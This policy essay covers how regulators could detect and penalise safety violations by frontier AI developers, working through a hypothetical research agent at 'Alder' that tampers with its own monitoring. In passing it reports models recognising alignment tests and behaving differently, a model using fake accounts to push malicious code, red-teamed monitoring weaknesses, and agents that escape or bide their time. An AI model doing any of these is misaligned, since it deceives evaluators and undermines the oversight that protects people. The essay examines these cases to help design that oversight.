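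The next reports showed that a developer can reach a plausible conclusion with a bad argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising it, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

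By August the company was less confident. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy for its models. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed earlier, which shows that a company can sincerely report that a safeguard works when it doesn't.

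In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but redacted nothing.

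These findings suggest that it would be hard to prove a near-AGI system safe. If Alder's safety case were similar, it would depend mostly on the agent's lack of ability, an argument that weakens as the model improves. Alder would eventually have to rely on the agent's good behaviour and the company's monitoring, and METR did not find Anthropic's evidence on either strong enough to rule out serious danger.

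So a developer might be able to meet a strict numerical limit for a weak model, but probably not for a near-AGI one. Cotra, of METR, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught the models to do well on them. She adds that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should spend more time producing evidence and less time checking claims.

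### The incentive to develop the missing science

Supporters of strict standards reply that companies will develop the science once they need it. The Future of Life Institute expects its tiers to drive companies to innovate to meet the requirements. If Alder could earn $1 billion a month from a model but could not release it without proof of safety, it would pay a great deal for that proof. It might move some of its best researchers from making models more capable to making them easier to verify. The same research would have much less commercial value to Alder if it could already meet the standard.

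This is a good reason to expect more effort, but it might not produce a proof. Miotti, who wants developers to prove safety, also says that experts admit they don't know how to control AGI. If proving safety turned out to be impossible with neural networks, the effective ban in the institute's tier 3 would be permanent, however much the companies spent. Some supporters would welcome a permanent ban, but legislators should know they may be voting for one.

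The incentive could also produce bad science, because Alder would save time and money by finding the weakest argument the regulator would accept. In the earlier calculation, it could meet the limit just by adjusting three percentages, and a regulator would need its own experts to notice.

Secrecy makes bad science harder to correct. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, especially if the information would help a less careful rival. But Cotra argues that developers need to see one another's evidence in enough detail to copy what works, and that outside scientists are more likely to challenge that evidence because they gain much less from rapid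 progress. A regulator could require developers to publish the safety evidence they rely on, while letting them withhold details that would mainly help others build more capable models. Safety evidence will often be hard to separate from those details, because a detailed account of how well an agent does research also helps competitors judge which methods are worth copying.

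## How violations would be detected

A developer that breaks a safety rule will usually hold most of the evidence, so a regulator has to get it from the company, from people who work there, or from outsiders the company lets in. The table lists seven ways the regulator might learn of a violation.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Who pays | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular self-reports | Risks the developer has assessed | The developer | Whatever the developer didn't measure |
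| Incident reports | Failures that somebody noticed | The developer | Failures that nobody noticed, or that fall outside the legal definition |
| Whistleblowers | Concealment and ignored warnings | Often the employee, in lost income | Problems that no employee sees |
| Outside tests | What a model can do, and how it behaves in a test | Taxpayers, donors or the developer | Behaviour that appears only in real work |
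| Audits | Whether the company did what it promised | The developer | Anything that changed after the audit |
| Licensed verifiers | Whether the safety work was good enough | The developer | Faults that a verifier would rather not find in a client |
| Resident supervisors | How the company works from day to day | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Problems the supervisors lack the skill or time to recognise |

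### What developers report

Self-reports are inexpensive, and several laws already require them. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure. They suggest standard reports on how a company divides its research spending, how it decides to use research agents more widely, and how it oversees them. Standard reports would also make false figures easier to spot. If Alder reported that customers used 60% of its computing power, for example, a regulator could check that against its sales.

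The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House, bans knowingly false statements in the reports that developers publish on their models. It also sets fines for false information in a developer's registration and for material misrepresentations in what the largest developers tell the government after a verifier's assessment. But it has no specific rule against false statements in the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Lying in a summary would probably still break the general federal law against deceiving the government. However, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false, which is hard when the company never checked whether it was true.

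Incident reports have the same weakness. Under the bill, the 72-hour deadline starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July, so the deadline would not have started until then. A developer that monitors its agents badly will find and report fewer incidents, so its record will look better than a more careful rival's. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to monitor their agents and by starting the deadline when competent monitoring would have found the incident.

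Victims can also raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but would require the government to review only developers' reports. An incident like Alder's, which harmed nobody outside the company, has no outside victim to report it.

### Employees who speak up

An employee can tell a regulator things that a company would leave out of its reports, such as that managers ignored a warning. California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The engineer who noticed the problem at Alder might not have that kind of job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation of the law, but what she saw may have been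 dangerous without being illegal.

An employee who reports a violation could also lose a lot of money, since staff at frontier developers often hold shares worth millions of dollars. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission counters similar incentives in finance by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is probably too little to persuade someone to risk a career at a frontier developer.

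Whistleblowing will also become less reliable as AI takes over research, because fewer people will see what happens. If twelve employees know about a violation and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. If only three know, the chance falls to 27%.

### Outside tests and audits

Outsiders can test a model without relying on the developer's account of it, but they usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on models and private information that participating companies shared. It assessed whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly did, which a regulator could not have learned by testing only public products.

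Deeper access can reveal faults in the safeguards as well as in the models. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week exercise found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents for misalignment. The two investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily. METR published the findings on 22 October, but they described the system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing it during the exercise.

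*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this kind of access routine. Independent auditors would see a company's confidential information, check its safety claims and compare its practices with the relevant standards. Each audit would state its level of assurance, because a long investigation justifies much more confidence than a quick check.

| Level | Time and access | What could still escape the auditor | Feasible when proposed? |
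|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months; tests of one system and some internal information | A more dangerous system elsewhere in the company | Yes |
| 2. Moderate | Months; deeper access, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Deliberate deception | Expected during 2026, with more investment |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Some well-hidden deception | No |
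| 4. Very high | Continuous checks of systems, hardware and management | In principle, no deception that matters | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first level 1 audits.

A level 1 audit of Alder would probably miss the problem, because the auditor would examine a product on sale, not the internal model that tampered with its monitoring. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". A level 2 auditor would have a much better chance of finding the problem, since somebody might mention the tool in an interview. But Alder's managers considered the matter closed and may never have recorded it as an incident. If they had also told staff to keep quiet, the auditor might need level 3 access.

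The auditor also has to look at how Alder uses a model, because the same model becomes more dangerous if Alder gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. A correct audit can therefore be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The FRONTIER Act has a weaker requirement. Its licensed verifiers must file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds, which only works if they notice the change.

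Under the bill, a developer may require its annual auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. These restrictions would protect the developer's secrets but make it harder to check the auditors' work later.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model acts in them as it would in real work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean that the model was sure, or that it behaved better as a result. The figure would be less worrying if the model suspected a test just as often during real work, because its suspicion would then not help it tell the two apart.

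If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose an unsafe agent never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations. If it never suspected a test, 14 tests would give a better than 95% chance of catching it. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, it would misbehave in only 0.8% of tests, and the tester would need 373 tests for the same 95% chance. If the agent could always recognise one kind of test, repeating that kind would never catch it.

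OpenAI has also found that its newer models increasingly recognize safety tests and change their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Testers can make a test more realistic by fixing inconsistent data or tool responses, which may reveal that it is a test. But a more capable model will probably be better at noticing small inconsistencies.

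Test results can be hard to interpret, as AISI's own work shows. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer uninvolved in the test to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. A regulator deciding whether to allow the newer models would have needed to know which explanation was correct.

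Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Under a law that did the same, a developer could not excuse a failed test by saying that the model knew it was a test, and a pass would not be enough to prove that the model was safe.

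Regulators could rely more on records of what agents do in real work. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Records of an agent's actions, such as which files it changed, should remain more reliable than records of its reasoning, though they may show less clearly what the agent was trying to do.

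### Who pays the verifier

An auditor or verifier that finds a serious problem may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, which was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue but mattered far more to its Houston office. Probably fewer than ten companies would have to hire a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so a single client could easily provide a third or half of a verifier's income.

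Under the bill, verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry before they get a licence. They would also have to disclose their sources of funding and certify in each report that they have no conflicts of interest. The government could order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent in practice.

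But the developer still chooses its verifier, and the bill sets no minimum term for the contract. Suppose a verifier has two clients, each paying $30 million a year. If a strict report creates a 30% chance that one of them leaves, the verifier loses an expected $9 million in annual fees. A lenient report might instead carry a 5% chance that the government discovers the problem and revokes the verifier's licence. That would end both contracts, so the expected loss is $3 million. The verifier would therefore expect to earn more by being lenient, even though it has no shares in its client and its fee doesn't depend on the result.

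The Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest could partly fix this by preventing developers from changing verifiers for several years. A better solution would be for the government to assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers, so that they could not lose a client by writing a strict report. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

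### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Dean Ball, who has criticised government licensing, proposes voluntary outside oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by customers who misused its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

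Ball argues that lawsuits are a bad way to govern misuse of a technology with so many uses. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise write the first safety standards. His scheme also has a safeguard against lenient private bodies. If the commission revoked a body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its protection, so careful companies would have a reason to avoid a body known for certifying careless ones. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence, because doing so would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong.

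Ball's scheme would cover a company's internal models and research practices, so an auditor might see signs of an accelerating research loop. But companies that joined would be protected only from lawsuits over misuse by customers. If Alder's research agent escaped and attacked another company, the victims could still sue Alder. The scheme would therefore give a developer with millions of customers a strong reason to join, but almost no reason to one that sold nothing and kept its best model for its own research.

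The scheme would also leave some victims without compensation from the developer. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million, or let victims sue if they could prove that a certified developer had been careless. Either change would be fairer to victims but would give developers less reason to join.

### Private verifiers or government inspectors

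The main argument for private verifiers is that governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who understand frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors can adapt faster, and that dividing the work among several organisations keeps any one institution from controlling all oversight. They still want the government to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Fathom, a non-profit that takes no money from frontier developers, developed the model of independent verification. It expects competition to improve verifiers' methods faster than lawmakers could rewrite a statute. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix known problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

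Private verifiers would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as an inspectorate. If a hundred suitable people exist, five competing verifiers would have an average of twenty each, and some of those people would spend their time winning clients. An inspectorate could assign all hundred to the most dangerous system. It could also compare confidential evidence from every developer, which competing verifiers could not easily do.

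A legislature could fix low government pay. Suppose six companies each spent only the FRONTIER Act's top-tier minimum of $10 billion over three years. A 0.5% levy on that spending would raise $100 million a year, enough to pay a hundred inspectors $500,000 each and leave half the money for computing and other costs. Congress would have to exempt the inspectors from ordinary civil service pay limits. AISI shows that a government body can do serious technical work, although the July incident happened during one of its tests.

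The stronger objection to an inspectorate is that a president could appoint a loyalist to run it and order inspections of disfavoured companies. Several private verifiers would be harder to control, but a developer that disliked its verifier could hire another. The best use of scarce expertise would probably be a mixed system, in which a public body assigned private specialists to each developer and kept a smaller expert staff to check their work. The specialists would not depend on the developer for work, and the government could challenge a bad report.

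### Supervisors inside the company

Even a good verifier may be away from the company for most of the year. The legal scholar Peter Wills proposed in 2025 that regulators supervise frontier developers continuously, much as they supervise large banks. A supervisor can ask for information at any time and raise a concern as soon as it sees one, even if the company hasn't broken a specific rule. Some bank supervisors work mainly at a single large bank, and nuclear regulators post inspectors at power plants.

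A supervisor at Alder with access to its logs could notice in June that a monitoring tool had stopped recording, and ask why. She could also check how carefully people reviewed the agent's plans before approving them. If Alder's forty researchers approved 2,000 plans in an hour each morning, each plan would get an average of 72 seconds of attention, a figure that a quarterly report probably wouldn't include.

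Placing ten supervisors at each of six companies would take only sixty people, but they would need to be very good. A supervisor who sat with Alder's staff every day might come to share their views or hope to work there. Rotating supervisors between companies and making them wait before joining a developer would reduce this risk, but would also make the job harder to fill. Supervisors would also need strict security checks, because their wide access would interest foreign spies.

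Supervisors also need the authority to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. A supervisor at Alder would need at least the power to suspend the agent's permissions for a few days while other experts examined the logs.

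## How large a penalty must be to deter

A supervisor who can suspend an agent for a few days gives the regulator time, but a company also needs a reason to comply when no supervisor is looking. Under most laws, that reason is the penalty. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper first published in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. A rational violator who cares only about average results will therefore obey if

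p × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the violation.

In an invented example, Alder can gain $4 billion by breaking a safety rule and has a one-in-four chance of being punished, so the penalty must exceed $16 billion to deter it. If the penalty is only $10 billion, the expected penalty is $2.5 billion, and Alder still gains $1.5 billion on average. If Alder expects to earn 20% a year on its money and would pay the penalty three years later, the delay raises the threshold to about $27.6 billion.

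The gain could easily be larger than $4 billion. For a company with a path to a $2 trillion valuation, like the one in Anthropic's prospectus, a violation that raised its chance of success by one percentage point would be worth about $20 billion. If the odds of being penalized were the same, only a penalty above $80 billion would deter the company.

A legislature may not want to deter every violation, though. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) bases the fine on the harm instead of the gain, dividing the harm by the chance of punishment. If Alder's violation did an expected $1 billion of harm and had a one-in-four chance of being punished, the fine would be $4 billion, and Alder would commit the violation and pay if caught. That is the right result for a minor breach that does more good than harm. If the expected harm were $50 billion, the fine would be $200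 billion. A regulator can estimate Alder's gain from the company's own business plans, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the harm.

Even a huge fine might not make up for weak inspection. In theory, a government can save money by catching few violators and fining them enormous amounts, but Polinsky and Shavell mention two reasons why this may not work: juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is very severe, and violators may try harder to avoid detection. Becker adds that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its size. The founders of AI companies probably like risk more than most people, since they have bet their careers on a technology that might have failed.

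### Fines compared with revenue

The table applies the main legal limits on fines to a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. Each row assumes a single violation, which lasts all year if the fine is charged daily.

| Ceiling | Maximum cost | Share of annual revenue | Largest gain it would deter at a one-in-four chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation (California) | $1 million | 0.002% | $250,000 |
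| $1 million per violation per day (FRONTIER Act) | $365 million | 0.73% | About $91 million |
| 3% of worldwide turnover (EU) | $1.5 billion | 3% | $375 million |
| $10 million per violation per day (FRONTIER Act, for defying an emergency order) | $3.65 billion | 7.3% | About $913 million |

This developer takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. None of the ceilings reaches $4 billion, so none would deter Alder's violation even if punishment were certain. The last ceiling is a stronger deterrent than its size suggests, because the government would be watching a company it had just ordered to stop, so the chance of punishment would be much higher than one in four.

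A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company, but it does little to deter a developer that sells nothing and keeps its best model for research. In Europe, such a developer would face a maximum fine of €15 million. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, tied its fines to the cost of training the model. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, objected that penalties should reflect risk, and that training costs, though easy to calculate, may be only weakly related to it.

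The way a court counts violations can matter more than the ceiling on each fine. Suppose Alder runs 1,200 agents without the monitoring the law requires. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine is at most $1 million a day if that is one violation, but up to $1.2 billion a day if each agent is a separate violation, which could pass $16 billion within two weeks. Courts sometimes count this way. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted roughly 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeals court later cut the total to about $302 million.

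A company can't predict how a court will count violations, so the same statute may deter one developer but not another. Lawmakers could fix this by defining the unit, for instance as one violation per model per day. To reach $16 billion, they would then have to write a very large fine into the statute, which is harder to pass than a small fine with an ambiguous unit.

A company caught breaking the rules risks its reputation as well as a fine. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites studies that found companies fear the reputational damage from a lawsuit more than the financial cost. That fear should help deter violations involving products on sale, but it should have less effect when a model is used only inside the company. Customers may also forgive a great deal if the offender has the best model.

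### Harm larger than the company

Raising a fine above what a company can pay adds no deterrence. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage, and who will treat the accident as though it cost $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof".

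Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. It could halve that chance by spending $800 million a year, which would prevent an expected $50 billion of harm a year. But the developer can lose only $100 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by just $500 million a year, and it decides not to spend the money.

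That calculation assumes strict liability, where care is no defence. Shavell shows that the problem is often smaller under negligence law, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. If a court would clear Alder for taking the precaution, Alder would avoid its full expected loss of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), so the precaution would be worth its $800 million cost. Ramakrishnan uses the same reasoning to favour negligence. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either a $1 trillion disaster or a $5 trillion one, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller one.

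However, negligence only helps if victims can prove the company was careless. If they had a 50% chance of proving it against Alder, its expected liability without the precaution would be only $500 million, and it would again skip the precaution. Negligence would change Alder's decision only if the chance of proof were above 80%. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to the secrecy around developers' safety measures and testing, which makes such proof difficult.

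The Future of Life Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) for strict liability, because victims can't prove fault they can't see. Its model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers pay for any catastrophe their models cause, without proof of fault. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own.

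The bill would cover an escaped research agent as well as a product on sale, but it doesn't require developers to carry insurance. Alder would still have no financial reason to care about damage beyond its own $100 billion. The bill also doesn't cover smaller harms, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would create no liability. In most cases its civil penalties are capped at $5 million per violation, less than an hour's revenue for the developer in the table.

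Ramakrishnan suggests a compromise for cases in which a model does something close to a crime. A court could let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, or make the developer prove that it was careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes similar presumptions in other proposals. A developer could then escape liability by taking real care, and its victims would not have to search its servers for proof. This seems better than either pure rule for harms that a company can at least partly pay for. None of these rules would work after a catastrophe that left no functioning court or no one to sue.

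### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that they risked but didn't cause. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks or pressures patients into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. A system that deceives people this way might have caused far worse harm. The court would therefore award punitive damages for the risks too large to insure, on top of ordinary compensation.

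*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out Weil's formula for one victim's share:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate: their chance multiplied by their cost.
- CP is this victim's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm of the kind that courts can compensate.
- EP measures how closely this victim's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved the injury would also halve the risk, EP is 1.
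- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose Alder's agent escapes and does $200 million of damage to other companies, one of which loses $2 million. The court decides that running the agent created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If it values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, close to the figures US regulators use, N is $80 billion. If that company's injury is as closely connected to the risk as the average victim's, its share is 1%, or $800 million. Alder would owe $80 billion in punitive damages across all the victims.

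The formula is clever because preventing some of the smaller harms wouldn't reduce Alder's bill. The same $80 billion would be divided among fewer victims. Alder can lower the bill only by reducing the risk of catastrophe or by preventing every harm that could lead to a lawsuit.

Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe. He relies on the two E terms to discourage this weakness in the scheme, since with them a company benefits more from reducing the harms most closely tied to the risk. But the terms have no effect if a company eliminates the warning signs entirely, because there are then no victims to bring a lawsuit.

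Estimating N is also very hard. Weil would have evaluators list the routes to a catastrophe, estimate the chance that the system could take each one, and multiply that by the chance that it would do so if able. The total would be a minimum, since the list might be incomplete. The court could use only what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or deployed the system. If one expert put the risk of extinction at one in a million and another put it at one in 100,000, the bill would be $80 billion under the first estimate and $800 billion under the second, and no existing test could show who was right. Alder couldn't pay the larger sum, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

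American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be lawful if they were much more than nine times the compensation. In the example, the award is 400 times the compensation. A legislature might avoid that limit by making the payment a civil penalty owed to the government, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

Victims would also have to show whose model harmed them, which Hugging Face did not know at first. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, expects more capable systems to hide their origins, which would make liability useless against them. He wants reliable records of where each model came from. Some harms follow from a developer's actions too indirectly for any court to hold it liable. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes information about its model, which leads rivals to rush out dangerous models of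 their own. The Future of Life Institute's bill handles the simpler case of a model built from another company's model. It makes every frontier developer in the chain liable for the whole harm and lets them divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

The most serious objection is that a catastrophe may come without any smaller harm before it. Weil accepts that near misses must be much more common than catastrophes for the scheme to work. If a developer and its insurers can pay at most $100 billion for each near miss, payments for 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover a loss of $100 trillion, but payments for ten would cover only $1 trillion, a tenth of the loss in Alder's example.

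A near-AGI system might give very few warnings, because an agent that understood its situation could behave well until it was able to do something irreversible. In an intelligence explosion, even a clear warning might come too late for a lawsuit to help. Weil says that if warnings turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve systems in advance, as they do with medicines. Warnings are quite likely to be rare from the systems that matter most here. Punitive damages are better suited to failures that recur, such as agents breaking out of badly secured tests.

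### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can increase the amount a company stands to lose. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and have insurers do the work of the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Insurers would have to pay the claims if they approved a dangerous developer, whereas a verifier that did so may lose its licence. Weil notes that in 1894 fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, because they lost money when buildings burned.

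If Alder had to buy $100 billion of cover and the insurer charged the true expected cost, the $800 million precaution would reduce the premium by $500 million a year. It would also reduce Alder's own expected losses by $500 million. Together these savings exceed the cost of the precaution, so Alder would take it.

This depends on whether the insurer can see what Alder does. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful when they can't. An insurer could easily check that Alder had installed monitoring on its security tests, but it would struggle to tell how carefully forty researchers read the agent's plans each morning. If the policy covered an accident in full and the premium didn't depend on that care, Alder would have little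 financial reason to insist on it.

Insurers can be judgment-proof too. They normally sell one company far less than $100 billion of cover, and Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more reason than Alder to care how bad it is. Weil therefore limits compulsory insurance to harms that private capital can pay for, and wants public oversight of the rest. Many precautions, such as better security and containment, would reduce both kinds of risk, but an insurer would not pay for one that reduced only the largest risks.

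A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers share any liability that one of them could not pay. Six companies worth $100 billion each could cover up to $600 billion. Each would also have a reason to monitor the others, and they understand the technology better than any insurer. But careful companies would have to pay for harm caused by careless ones, and $600 billion is only 6% of the loss in Alder's example.

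Insurance also can't replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that victims can't sue has little to insure. However, Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, because their findings could help the people suing them. Insurers could partly offset this by charging more for systems that nobody has studied.

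Weil and Ramakrishnan once disagreed more sharply. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) rejected the view, which Ramakrishnan shared, that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan now calls advance regulation urgent, and Weil wants targeted public oversight of the risks that insurers can't price. For near-AGI systems, Ramakrishnan seems right to put regulation first, because lawsuits handle the largest harms worst.

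### Prison for individuals

Shareholders pay a company's fine, and the managers who broke the law may have left by then. Prison punishes those managers directly, and the threat of it can still deter them when the company has no more money to lose. Polinsky and Shavell argue that governments should use prison only after raising fines as high as they can go, because imprisoning people is expensive. Fines reach that limit when a developer might cause more damage than it could ever pay for.

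The FRONTIER Act limits prison to wilful defiance of an emergency order. This limit is sensible because the government can prove that it delivered the order and that the work continued. Wilful breach of a general duty to monitor agents properly would be much harder to prove. Alder's managers repaired the broken monitoring tool and considered the matter closed, which may have been careless but was probably not a deliberate crime. As AI makes more of the decisions, prosecutors will also find fewer people who knowingly made a bad one.

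A law can hold executives criminally liable without proof that they knew about a violation. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. His fine was $250. A similar rule with a 20-year sentence would be very harsh on an executive who had tried to run a safe company, and juries might refuse to convict.

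A narrower crime would be easier to prove. American law already requires the heads of public companies to certify their financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully signing a false certificate. Lawmakers could require a named executive to certify every three months that the company's monitoring worked and that staff had reported all known failures. The executive would have a strong reason to check that both were true. A prosecutor would have to prove that the executive knew the certificate was false, but not how dangerous the model was.

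The threat of prison could also make people hide problems. The engineer at Alder might keep quiet for fear that prosecutors would blame her, and managers might stop putting their worries in writing. Lawmakers could protect employees who report early and reduce penalties for companies that report themselves. In the first example, Alder faces a one-in-four chance of a $16 billion penalty, so keeping quiet after a violation costs it an expected $4 billion. If it could report itself and pay $3.9 billion, reporting would be cheaper. This would weaken deterrence very little, and regulators would learn about the violation while there was still time to act.

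### Dissolution and the loss of permission

The Sanders-Casar bill would punish companies with forced dissolution, which can't cost the owners more than the company is worth. For Alder that is $100 billion, so at a one-in-four chance of punishment, dissolution would deter violations that gain the company up to $25 billion. Dissolution also gives a company that has already broken the ban no reason to stop, because the penalty is the same for a year of forbidden work as for a month.

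Most of the people hurt by shutting down a developer, including employees and customers, would have had no part in the violation. The staff could take what they knew to a rival, and someone would still have to deal with the models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

A penalty that destroyed a developer would be very hard to reverse if it proved mistaken. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice. The firm gave up auditing public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. A government that needed a developer's help would be especially reluctant to destroy it.

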